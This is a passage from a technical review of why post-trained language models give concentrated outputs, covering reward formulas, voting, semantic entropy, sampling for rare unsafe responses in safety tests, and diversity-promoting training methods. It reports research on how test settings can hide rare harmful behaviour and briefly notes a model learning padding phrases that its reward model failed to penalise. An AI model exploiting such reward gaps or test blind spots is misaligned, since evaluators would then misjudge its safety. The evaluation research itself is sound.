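### Right-or-wrong rewards

In mathematics and programming, developers often use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. By the formula above, correct answers then keep their probabilities relative to one another, while wrong answers become less likely relative to correct ones by a factor of exp(1/β). The optimum is narrower only because wrong answers lose probability. Without the penalty, any mixture of correct answers earns the full reward, so the objective doesn't determine which mixture training produces. That depends on the path training takes.

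Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that path in a simple setting, where training directly adjusts one logit for each answer. The advantage of an answer, a, is its reward minus the current average reward. As training proceeds, the ratio between answers i and j changes at the rate

d/dt ln( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

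Training samples common answers more often and so updates on them more, which in effect multiplies each answer's advantage by its probability. If two answers are both correct, the more common one therefore gains more probability.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30 per cent of the time, another correct answer 20 per cent, and a wrong answer 50 per cent. The ratio between the two correct answers starts at 1.5. Under the equation, it rises to 4.8 by the time 99 per cent of answers are correct, and to nearly 13 by 99.9 per cent. At that point the second answer, though correct, has fallen from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent.

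Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable and say that it doesn't depend on unequal rewards. But in their equation, if every answer has the same reward, every advantage is zero and nothing changes. The drift requires an answer with a lower reward, and it slows as that answer disappears. They also say that the drift continues under a KL penalty, but the penalty changes the objective, and at the penalised optimum equally rewarded answers keep the original ratio of their probabilities. Real models are more complicated because all answers share the same weights.

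Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by that answer's probability, which cancels the advantage of common answers. Training then converges to a distribution in which each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, so two correct answers end up equally likely. They add the scaling to GRPO, a standard method that samples a group of responses and scores each against the group's average, and they estimate an answer's probability from its frequency in the group.

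On a grid with four equally good regions, plain GRPO ended up mostly in one of them, while the scaled version covered all four and reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

For open-ended text, the method depends on deciding which responses count as the same answer. If all the responses in a group are different strings and are not matched by meaning, each gets the same estimated probability and the correction cancels out. Giving answers shares of the output in proportion to their rewards can also preserve many poor answers. If ten answers each earn a reward of 1 and a thousand each earn 0.01, the thousand poor answers would take half of the output.

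### Do raters favour familiar text?

Rewards often come from human preferences, so training can pass raters' biases on to the model. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes the concentration to typicality bias, a tendency to prefer text that sounds familiar. Skobelev and colleagues report that annotators tended to choose the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability, even when both were equally correct. But equally correct responses can differ in quality. Clear, fluent writing is both more probable and better, so some of this tendency may reflect good judgement.

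One can work out what such a bias would do. Suppose that the reward is the response's real usefulness, u(y), plus α ln π_ref(y), where α measures how much raters favour the familiar. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( u(y) / β )

Among equally useful responses, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature of whole responses to 1/(1 + α/β). If α equals β, that temperature is 0.5, and odds of 9 to 1 between two responses become 81 to 1. Training would therefore sharpen the model's output even when it is sampled at a temperature of 1. A small bias α can be enough if β is also small, because the temperature depends only on their ratio.

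If typicality bias explains the narrowing, the trained model should rank equally good answers in the same order as the base model. But in janus's random-number test, the ranking in text-davinci-002 looked unrelated to the one in davinci. Typicality bias may contribute to the narrowing, but something else must have changed that ranking.

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a prompt that asks the model for several responses at once. The prompt increases diversity, which shows that training had not erased the alternatives. The increase is weak evidence for typicality bias in particular, since asking for several responses would increase diversity no matter what had caused one answer to dominate.

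### Reinforcement learning or supervised tuning

RLHF is the stage of post-training most often blamed for the concentration, but the evidence that it is responsible is mixed. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found that the outputs of text-davinci-002, a supervised model, were more concentrated than those of models trained with RLHF. But text-davinci-002 was trained partly on the outputs of earlier post-trained models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

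Later work doesn't fully support either side. Skobelev and colleagues cite a study by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF reduced diversity in summaries but made no meaningful difference in instruction following. They also cite Karouzos and colleagues, who found in 2026 that the largest loss of diversity came during supervised tuning in some model families and, in others, during direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Results from Murthy and colleagues also suggest that preference learning reduces diversity further after instruction tuning.

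Supervised tuning can narrow output without any reward, simply because the examples are few. Suppose that three answers are equally good and a model copies the frequencies it sees in six examples. It might see four of one answer and one of each of the others. Another set of examples would favour another answer, but nearly every set favours something. If N is the effective number of answers and n the number of examples, Skobelev and colleagues show that the chance of two outputs matching rises on average by a factor of

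1 + (N − 1) / n

With three answers and six examples, that is 1.33. The formula applies to a model that keeps a separate tally for each prompt. Neural networks generalise between prompts, so the formula shows the mechanism but not the size of the effect.

Their experiments suggest that the effect can be large. They gave four small post-trained models a demographic profile and a question from an opinion survey, then divided the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two real respondents' answers match. For three of the models, the typical ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9 before any further training. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started at about 1, close to the human level. Tuning it on a small number of real answers from one survey raised its ratio to 2.2, but tuning on much larger samples brought it back to 1.

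These ratios come from the models' probabilities at a temperature of 1, so neither the temperature nor a cut-off can have affected them. They also show that post-training doesn't always leave a model too narrow. On programming problems, both Qwen models wrote programs that differed more from one another than human solutions did. That comparison is less reliable because it left out programs with invalid syntax, which made up most of those two models' output.

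### How much each cause contributes

Any exact split of the concentration between temperature and training would be arbitrary, because their effects multiply. Sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds between two answers by T, whatever odds training has produced. Suppose again that two answers start at 60 to 40. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the leading answer's probability to 64 per cent, and lowering it to 0.2 raises it to 88 per cent. Training with a reward difference of 0.2 and β at 0.05 raises it to about 99 per cent at a temperature of 1, so lowering the temperature after that can add very little.

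Lake and colleagues held the temperature at 0.5 and found that post-training tripled the overlap between answers to open-ended questions. Jiang and colleagues found that most pairs of responses were still very similar at a temperature of 2. Training is therefore the main cause of the concentration in post-trained models at the common default temperatures of 0.7 to 1. Temperatures below 1 add to it, but at 1 with no cut-off, training is the only cause.

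Temperature affects concentration much more below about 0.5, especially where training has left substantial probability on less likely outputs. At temperature zero, nearly all remaining variation comes from numerical rounding, even in a base model.

It is much less clear how much each stage of training contributes. The base model may already spread its probability unevenly, supervised tuning may copy an unbalanced set of examples, and rewards may increase whatever lead an answer already has. Separating these effects would require saving the model after each stage, asking every version the same questions at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and grouping the answers by meaning. It would also require hundreds of answers per question, because 15 are too few to tell whether training has removed an answer or only made it rare.

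## What concentration does to tests that sample and group answers

Many tests of language models draw several answers to a question and compare them. Some use the most common answer, some treat disagreement as a sign of error, and safety tests count the unsafe answers. The result depends on how the model spreads its probability over answers, and also on the temperature and number of samples the tester chose.

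### Trusting the largest group

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, suits questions with a short final answer, such as a sum. It samples several responses at a temperature above zero, groups matching final answers, and returns the most common one.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise. A majority vote over eleven responses is then right 75 per cent of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40 per cent of the time, the vote is right 25 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single response. Voting favours whichever answer is already more common, much as a low temperature does. Voting and low temperature can give different answers when the model reasons first, because greedy decoding follows one line of reasoning, while a vote adds up all the lines that reach the same answer.

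Voting relies on only part of the few-clusters assumption. The correct responses must form a single group, and no single error can be more common than that group, but the errors can be spread over many different answers. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 30 per cent and seventy wrong answers have 1 per cent each, the right answer will nearly always win a vote among thirty samples.

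Pishehvar and colleagues found that voting helped a small model, Gemma-3 1B, on 250 school-level maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The voted answer was right on 31.2 per cent of the problems when the model sampled three answers to each, 36.4 per cent with five and 39.2 per cent with ten. Another run with ten samples on the same problems scored 37.2 per cent, so the gain from five to ten samples may be mostly chance.

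Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, describe a programming problem on which voting fails. GPT-4o wrote a correct program 7 per cent of the time and made its most common error 23 per cent of the time. Drawing more samples here makes a wrong result more likely. With those probabilities, correct programs outnumber that error in about 10 per cent of samples of ten, but in only about 3 per cent of samples of thirty.

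Researchers drew thirty programs for each problem from three models and grouped the programs by what they did when run. The largest group was wrong in 52 per cent of cases. This figure overstates the problem with voting, because many of those samples contained no correct program. When at least one program was correct, a wrong group was larger than every correct group in only 12 per cent of cases.

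Voting is less suitable for problems with several valid outputs, because correct programs can split into many groups while an error stays in one. Dai and colleagues tested 31 such problems. They also tried a stricter rule that accepts an answer only if its group holds at least half of the samples. For DeepSeek-V3, one of the models, only 12.5 per cent of the answers that passed were right.

Their own method has the model solve a second, related problem, such as working out the input from the output, and keeps programs whose answers to the two problems are consistent. Because the second problem usually needs a different algorithm, the same mistake is less likely to appear in both. On ordinary problems, the accepted answers were right about 7 percentage points more often than under the half-the-samples rule. However, the method used 4.9 times as many tokens as voting, and it works only for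 tasks where software can check one answer against another.

### Reading doubt from the spread

Semantic entropy begins with the same steps as voting, but it uses the spread over the groups to judge whether the model is likely to be wrong. The tester picks a cut-off, usually using questions with known answers. Above the cut-off, the software may decline to answer or pass the question to a person or a larger model. At temperature zero the method is useless, because the samples are nearly identical and every question gets an entropy of zero.

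The method also assumes that the sample is large enough to estimate each group's share and that the model gives conflicting answers when it is wrong.

Both can hold well enough in practice. Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Pishehvar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.871 on GSM8K problems, using ten samples at a temperature of 0.7. In a separate comparison of sample sizes, the score was 0.791 with three samples, 0.865 with five and 0.862 with ten, so five were enough for this task.

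A high score can also come from how hard the question looks, rather than from disagreement among the samples. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy scored 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, while a rule based only on the number of digits and operations in the question scored 0.839 and 0.830. The samples therefore added almost nothing. On GSM8K, by contrast, the number of steps in the reference solution scored only 0.649, so the samples carried extra information.

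### One wrong answer, repeated

Semantic entropy can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors on questions the models could answer, meaning that one greedy response and five sampled ones were all correct. They then changed the wording around the question and checked for new mistakes. For example, Llama-3.1-8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

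The researchers measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and set each cut-off where it best separated right from wrong answers. Between 9 and 43 per cent of the wrong answers were still classed as certain, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. For the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, the figure using semantic entropy was 23 per cent on one set of trivia questions and 31 per cent on another.

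Any imperfect cut-off leaves some errors on the wrong side, so these figures alone don't prove that confident mistakes are a distinct kind. Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same mistakes recurred under other harmless prompts. On one dataset, the sets of confident mistakes from two prompts overlapped by 13 to 27 per cent, compared with 4 to 10 per cent for same-sized random sets of mistakes. Confident mistakes are more persistent than others, though most still depend on the prompt.

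With the Mistral models, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 produced even more confident mistakes, as one would expect from the arithmetic of temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives a wrong answer 70 per cent of the time and the right one 30 per cent, and that a single token decides between them. Ten samples will then all give the wrong answer about 3 per cent of the time. With the same model, this rises to 19 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and 87 per cent at 0.2.

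Lower temperatures also reduce the entropy of answers to questions that the model gets right. The measure may therefore separate right from wrong just as well at 0.5, even though more mistakes have low entropy. But a cut-off chosen at temperature 1 will let through too many errors at 0.5, so testers have to reset it whenever they change the temperature.

Popular misconceptions are the hardest case for these tests. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common false beliefs. Semantic entropy scored 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 for the four models compared, only slightly better than chance. A model that has learned a misconception from its training text may repeat it as consistently as a fact.

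Cho and colleagues got much better results, 0.80 to 0.94, from a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled pairs of right and wrong answers and classified answers that the researchers supplied, while semantic entropy used no labels. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than chance on other datasets, and sometimes worse. Still, the probe's success suggests that the model's activations can contain information about an error that never shows up as disagreement between samples.

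Ma and colleagues propose semantic energy, a remedy that needs no labels. It groups the samples as before but then uses the raw logits of the chosen tokens instead of their probabilities. Softmax keeps only the differences between logits, so two tokens with logits of 12 and 10 get the same probabilities as two with logits of 5 and 3, about 88 and 12 per cent. Ma and colleagues argue that higher logits indicate that the model has had more training on a subject, and they treat low logits as a warning.

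When all the samples fell into one group, semantic entropy scored 0.5, since its value was zero for every question. Semantic energy did better, scoring between 0.589 and 0.667 across two models and two datasets, but even the highest score means that it rates a wrong unanimous answer as more doubtful than a right one only two times in three. The method also has a theoretical weakness, because it relies on the overall level of the logits. Training doesn't directly set that level, since adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the usual training loss. The method also requires access to logits, which companies often don't provide.

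### Groups that a small sample misses

The few-clusters assumption also fails when there are more groups than a sample can contain. Dai and colleagues sampled GPT-4o at temperature 1 on 175 recent programming problems. The average semantic entropy was 1.22 with five programs per problem and 2.23 with thirty. If they used natural logarithms, the effective number of different programs (the exponential of the Shannon entropy) rose from about 3.4 to about 9.3.

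Five samples can't give an entropy above ln 5, or 1.61, even if every program is different, so a small sample can understate the model's diversity. Measured diversity grew much more slowly beyond thirty samples, and Dai and colleagues chose that number as a compromise between precision and computation. Some groups may still not have appeared by then. The average also combines easy problems, which may have one or two groups, with hard ones that may have dozens.

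Missing some groups does little harm to a warning signal as long as the tester uses the same number of samples throughout. It causes errors when someone compares an entropy from five samples with one from thirty, or treats the groups in a small sample as a complete list of what the model can do. The share of sampled programs that appear only once is roughly the chance that the next one will be new, as with the factual claims that Wright and colleagues counted.

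Grouping errors can also cause the opposite problem, splitting answers that agree into separate groups. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Australia, several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented details about its region and history. The entailment test therefore put them in separate groups, and the entropy rose nearly to its maximum. Extracting the short answer before grouping fixed this. Attaching the question to each answer, which Kuhn and colleagues had done to improve matching, increased the splitting here because the entailment model then rejected matches between nearly identical answers.

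### Looking for a rare behaviour

Safety tests often count how many responses contain a behaviour that developers don't want, such as a false claim or help with a crime. The simplest way to see what temperature does to this count is to treat good and bad behaviour as two whole alternatives. If the bad one has probability p at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T it has

q = p^(1/T) / ( p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T) )

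and the number of samples needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

| Temperature | Behaviour with 5% at T = 1 | Samples needed to see it | Behaviour with 60% at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 1.5% | 203 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.28% | about 1,080 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 0.00004% | about 7.4 million | 88% |

A low temperature hides minority behaviour and exaggerates majority behaviour, and an average over many prompts can conceal both effects. Suppose a test has 90 prompts with a 5 per cent rate of bad behaviour and ten with a 60 per cent rate. The average rate is 10.5 per cent at a temperature of 1, 7.2 per cent at 0.5 and 10 per cent near zero. The first and last averages are almost the same, but near zero the 90 milder prompts appear safe.

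Models sample one token at a time, so these numbers are exact only if a single choice between two tokens decides the behaviour. If the good behaviour has 95 possible openings with a probability of 1 per cent each, and the bad behaviour has one with 5 per cent, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of the bad behaviour from 5 to 21 per cent. At 0.2 it reaches 97 per cent. If the bad behaviour instead has 50 openings at 0.1 per cent each, and the good behaviour has one at 95 per cent, the probability of the bad behaviour falls from 5 to 0.006 per cent at 0.5, far below the 0.28 per cent in the table.

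A sampling cut-off can matter even more than the temperature. If a token with 95 per cent probability starts the good behaviour, top-p sampling at 0.9 always picks that token, so the test never shows the bad behaviour.

When a test finds no instance of a behaviour, the tester can still put an upper limit on how common it is. If the behaviour's true rate is p, the chance that none of n samples shows it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a limit of about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. The limit is about 1 per cent after 300 samples and 0.3 per cent after 1,000. The approximation is slightly too high for very small samples, giving 30 per cent for ten samples when the exact limit is 26 per cent.

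The limit applies only at the settings used in the test. In the model with two alternatives, a behaviour that occurs 1 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5 occurs about 9 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. Three hundred clean samples at 0.5 are therefore much weaker evidence of how the model will behave for users who run it at 1. If the tester draws one response to each of 300 different prompts, the limit applies to the average rate across prompts of that kind, and the rate for any one prompt could be far higher.

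### What happens when testers ask again

A test that uses each question only once can easily give a different result when repeated. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four post-trained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request twenty times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A seed is the number that starts the software's random draws. Another language model classified each response as a refusal, compliance or partial compliance.

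The verdict changed at least once in the twenty responses for 18 to 28 per cent of the requests, depending on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict changed across the five seeds for 5.1 per cent of requests at a temperature of 0 and for 23.6 per cent at 1. The other three models showed smaller increases.

Some of this instability comes from the judge. The proportion of changed verdicts for the same Llama model was 27 per cent with the first judge and 32 per cent with a second, and the two agreed on 89.1 per cent of the responses they both labelled. Many of the unstable requests also had no obvious right verdict. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, 89 per cent were unstable for Llama, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. "Unstable" therefore often means that a model varied between partial and full help on a borderline request, rather than that it suddenly helped with something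 seriously harmful.

More changes of verdict didn't mean more compliance either. Full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1 (3 per cent). Larsen suggests that the responses may have been less coherent, but the opposite effects on common and rare behaviours could also contribute.

When Larsen pooled all the temperatures, a single Llama response matched the overall verdict for 92.5 per cent of requests. Agreement was 98.7 per cent at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, and more at higher ones. This advice is reasonable for finding a model's usual verdict but inadequate for finding rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 5 per cent of responses at temperature 1, five samples have a 77 per cent chance of missing it.

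Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much such a small sample can miss. For each of 313 harmful requests, none written to trick the model, they compared one greedy response with 10,000 responses sampled at a temperature of 1. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples |
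|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama at first gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

With this many samples, even a very small error rate in the judge matters. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag something for 63 per cent of the requests, even if the model never misbehaved. The Olmo results suggest that the real error rate was lower, because even if every flagged Olmo response was a mistake, the judge was wrong only about twice in 100,000 responses. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the Llama result, unless the judge made many more of them on Llama's responses.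 The comparison with greedy decoding changes both the temperature and the number of samples, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

These models are small, and the percentages may not carry over to the strongest current ones, but the statistical problem does because companies serve their models to so many people. A behaviour that appears once in a million responses will occur about once a day in a service that handles a million requests daily. To rule out a higher rate, a tester would need about three million samples without the behaviour.

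### Estimating a rate without millions of samples

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses the difference between finding a failure and estimating its probability. A determined search may find a response that users would almost never see. Several recent methods are therefore designed to produce rare failures more often while tracking how rare they are.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful responses much more often, by shifting its internal activations, and sample from the copy. Each harmful response then gets a weight to correct for this:

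estimated rate = (1/k) Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here k is the number of samples, h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the response's probabilities under the original and the altered model. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 2 under the altered one. Each harmful sample then has a weight p(x)/q(x) of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful, which gives an estimate of about 0.0001. Five hundred samples from the original model would contain no harmful response 95 per cent of the time.

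On their benchmarks, the estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The direct estimates used 10,000 samples, so they can't confirm rates much below 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling can also give too low a figure if the original model misbehaves in a way that the altered copy almost never does. The formula is right on average only because a very rare sample would carry an enormous weight, and most tests wouldn't include that sample. The tester also needs both models' token probabilities.

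Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of an altered copy. Their software starts many responses and periodically checks which unfinished ones seem most likely to end in the rare behaviour. It then samples more continuations of those and adjusts their weights so that the extra samples don't inflate the estimate. The method's efficiency depends on recognising these responses early, which should be harder when the rare behaviour appears only in the last sentence.

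All of this concerns one fixed prompt, but Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to get around the model's training, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the probability of harm when another user words the same request differently.

Other methods estimate risk over many prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test prompt was to produce the unwanted behaviour and tracked how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added prompts. The growth was regular enough to forecast the worst cases among up to a thousand times as many prompts. The forecast assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, so it doesn't cover new kinds of request.

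Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often models behave in extreme ways without access to the models' internals. They test models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They use another model to help define a probability distribution over prompts, then move in stages towards prompts that produce more severe behaviour. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often the models consumed extreme amounts of computing resources. Because the prompts are artificially generated, the estimates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often real users will see the behaviour.

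### What a sound test should report

A reader can't interpret a rate of misbehaviour without knowing the temperature, any top-p or similar cut-off, and the number of samples per prompt. Testers should use the settings that users will have. If users can change them, the test should also include a run at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, because that run samples from the model's own probabilities. The same settings affect which responses a training method receives.

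Rates for individual prompts are more informative than a single average, and each observed rate of zero needs an upper limit. If a tester draws 300 responses to each of 50 prompts and finds nothing, the average rate is below about 0.02 per cent, but the limit for any one prompt chosen in advance is 1 per cent. For a limit that holds for all 50 prompts at once with 95 per cent confidence, the 3 in 3/n becomes about 6.9, which gives 2.3 per cent. Testing several wordings of each request would show how much the result depends on phrasing.

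The tester should also report how often the judge wrongly flags harmless responses and how often it misses harmful ones. If some verdicts are uncertain, the tester can give two rates, one that counts the doubtful responses as harmful and one that doesn't.

For tests that group answers, the rule for matching two answers matters as much as the temperature. Testers should publish that rule, the share of answers in the largest group, and the number of answers that appeared only once, preferably at two or more sample sizes. If they use semantic entropy to warn of errors, they should also report how often unanimous answers were wrong, since semantic entropy can't detect those errors.

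## Training that rewards diverse responses

A reward that scores each response separately does not reward variety across responses. Several research groups have therefore changed the reward or the training examples. Some of their methods sample a pool of responses to each prompt and favour the unusual ones, so the results depend on what the pool contains.

### Preferring rare, good responses

For direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers often build each pair of preferred and rejected responses by scoring a pool with a reward model and taking the best and the worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the training step but chose the pairs differently. Their method, DivPO, has three steps:

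1. Sample a pool of responses to a prompt and score each one with a reward model.
2. Put the responses within ρ per cent of the top of the score range into a "chosen" set, and those within ρ per cent of the bottom into a "rejected" set.
3. Prefer the rarest response in the chosen set, and reject the most common one in the rejected set.

If the scores run from 2 to 12 and ρ is 30, responses scoring at least 9 can be preferred and those scoring at most 5 can be rejected. When ρ is zero, the method is ordinary DPO. A response counts as rare if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are uncommon in the pool, or if another language model picks it as the most unusual.

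The first test used a single prompt asking for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 answers from each model at a temperature of 1. For each attribute, they divided the number of different values by the number of answers in the right format. Averaged over the three attributes, this ratio was 24.1 per cent for the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8.5 per cent after DPO and 54.1 per cent after DivPO. The reported gain of 45.6 per cent is the difference between DivPO and DPO in percentage points; DivPO's ratio was more than six times DPO's. GPT-4o scored 1.2 per cent, with about 38 different occupations in 10,000 answers.

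This task suits DivPO unusually well because every answer in the right format received the same reward, so DivPO chose the preferred one by rarity alone. Training and testing used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the variety extends to other prompts.

The other main result, a 74.6 per cent increase in story diversity, was measured on lists of words rather than on stories. The model had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30, sixteen lists from the DivPO model contained 54.3 distinct words on average, compared with 31.1 for DPO and 47.8 for the original model. The DivPO lists' average reward score was 6.4 per cent lower than DPO's but well above the original model's. When the original Llama then wrote one-paragraph stories from these lists, the stories based on DivPO's words had only 15 per cent more distinct words than those based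 on DPO's.

### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, attribute much of the narrowing to the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the reference model. The penalty is the difference between two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The cross-entropy, H(π, π_ref), is high when the trained model writes responses that have a low probability under the reference model. The entropy, H(π), is high when the trained model spreads its probability over many responses. Ordinary training gives both the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, α, and maximises

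E[ r(y) ] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

The optimum is then

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp( r(y) / α )

Suppose that 80 per cent of raters prefer one response to another, and that the reference model gives both the same probability. Reward models usually treat the difference in reward as the log-odds of the raters' preference, which is ln 4 here. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the optimal policy is 4^10, or about a million, times as likely to produce the preferred response as the other.

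| α | Share of the preferred response |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training) | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 1 | 80% |

At α = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with intermediate values of α. Some disagreement between raters is error, so a model that reproduces all of the disagreement will give bad answers more often. In one of the study's datasets, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time.

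Raising α to twice β has the same effect on the optimum as sampling whole responses from the ordinary trained model at a temperature of 2. This does less damage than raising the token temperature, which adds a risk of nonsense at every step. At a token temperature of 1.4, one of the DPO model's two-sentence stories about a doctor ended in a jumble of code and stray symbols.

Slocum and colleagues compared the methods on three measures of diversity and three of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than a higher token temperature did in all nine pairs of measures. In six of the nine, it also beat every sampling method they tried, including top-p and min-p.

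They also drew 128 responses to each of 200 problems from two mathematics benchmarks, and counted a problem as solved if any response was right. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard problems from GSM8K, which a separate model had needed more than 64 attempts to solve, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10 per cent and DPO with a raised temperature by 4 per cent. It needed 84 samples to match DPO's result with 128. Only a fraction of the 200 problems were hard, so these margins are uncertain. This scoring does not penalise wrong attempts, so the gain is useful mainly where software can recognise a correct answer.

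Soft Preference Learning trains on ordinary preference pairs, so it doesn't need a pool of responses or a rule for grouping them. Without such a rule, however, it can't distinguish a new idea from a new wording. In the earlier example where one idea had 60 rare wordings and another had four common ones, setting α to twice β would increase the variety of wordings but cut the second idea's share from 40 to 17 per cent. Slocum and colleagues did not test for this effect. One of their diversity measures, a language model's rating of how much the content differed, rose less than the others and fell at the highest settings, but poorer text could also explain that.

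### Numbered roles and a quality threshold

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which trains one model to answer in several ways on request. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time with a different instruction: "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. The numbers have no meaning at first. Each response then earns the reward

r = quality + λ × g × d − penalties

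Here d is half the cosine distance between the response's embedding and the nearest embedding among the other five responses. Because d depends only on the nearest one, a single odd response can't raise the diversity reward of five near-copies. The gate, g, is 1 if a reward model's score for the response reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the weight of diversity. Without a role number, the model gives its standard answer.

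Before training, the original model answers each prompt five times, and the threshold for that prompt is the lowest of the five scores plus a fraction of the gap between the average and the highest. The threshold therefore excludes responses that are clearly worse than the original model's, but responses don't have to be especially good to pass.

The gate withholds the diversity reward from irrelevant and malformed answers, which would otherwise be an easy way to earn it. The researchers also credit the gate with preventing language switching and padding, but the full reward has separate penalties for these. One model, GLM-4-9B, mixed languages so badly that they had to raise the penalty for it. The model also learned to open its answers with needless phrases. The gate didn't prevent this because it can only stop faults that the reward model detects, and the reward model failed to mark these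 phrases down.

To see which parts of the method mattered, the researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B with different rewards. They measured diversity as the average cosine distance between responses to held-out open-ended questions, and accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, with the role instructions switched on.

| Reward in training | Diversity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.131 | 61.8% |
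| Diversity only | 0.993 | 10.7% |
| Quality + diversity, no gate, weight 1 | 0.204 | 68.0% |
| Quality + diversity, no gate, weight 10 | 0.976 | 5.7% |
| Gate, one role | 0.239 | 69.9% |
| Gate, six roles | 0.257 | 71.6% |

Rewarding diversity alone produced responses that had almost nothing in common and were mostly wrong. A reward that added quality and diversity worked only with a small weight on diversity, while the gate worked with a diversity weight of 100.

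After twice as much training, MoDA reached a diversity of 0.482, compared with 0.132 for the original model and 0.274 for DivPO. Accuracy in standard mode rose from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent, mostly because of gains on two multiple-choice tests on which the original model did badly. Both diversity and quality improved on NoveltyBench, a set of creative prompts. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports a diversity gain of 265 per cent in the full paper but only 29.1 per cent in the abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

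The results were more worrying when the model reasoned before answering. Diversity on the open-ended questions rose to 0.909, an average cosine similarity of about 0.09. In the *Artificial Hivemind* study, responses to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The two studies' figures may not be directly comparable, because embedding models scale similarity differently, but answers to the same question should share a subject, so some of MoDA's answers may have been off topic. The researchers did not score the quality of these answers. In this setting, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39 on NoveltyBench, but only from 3.93 to 3.71 on a test of scientific hypotheses.

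### Learning variety from examples

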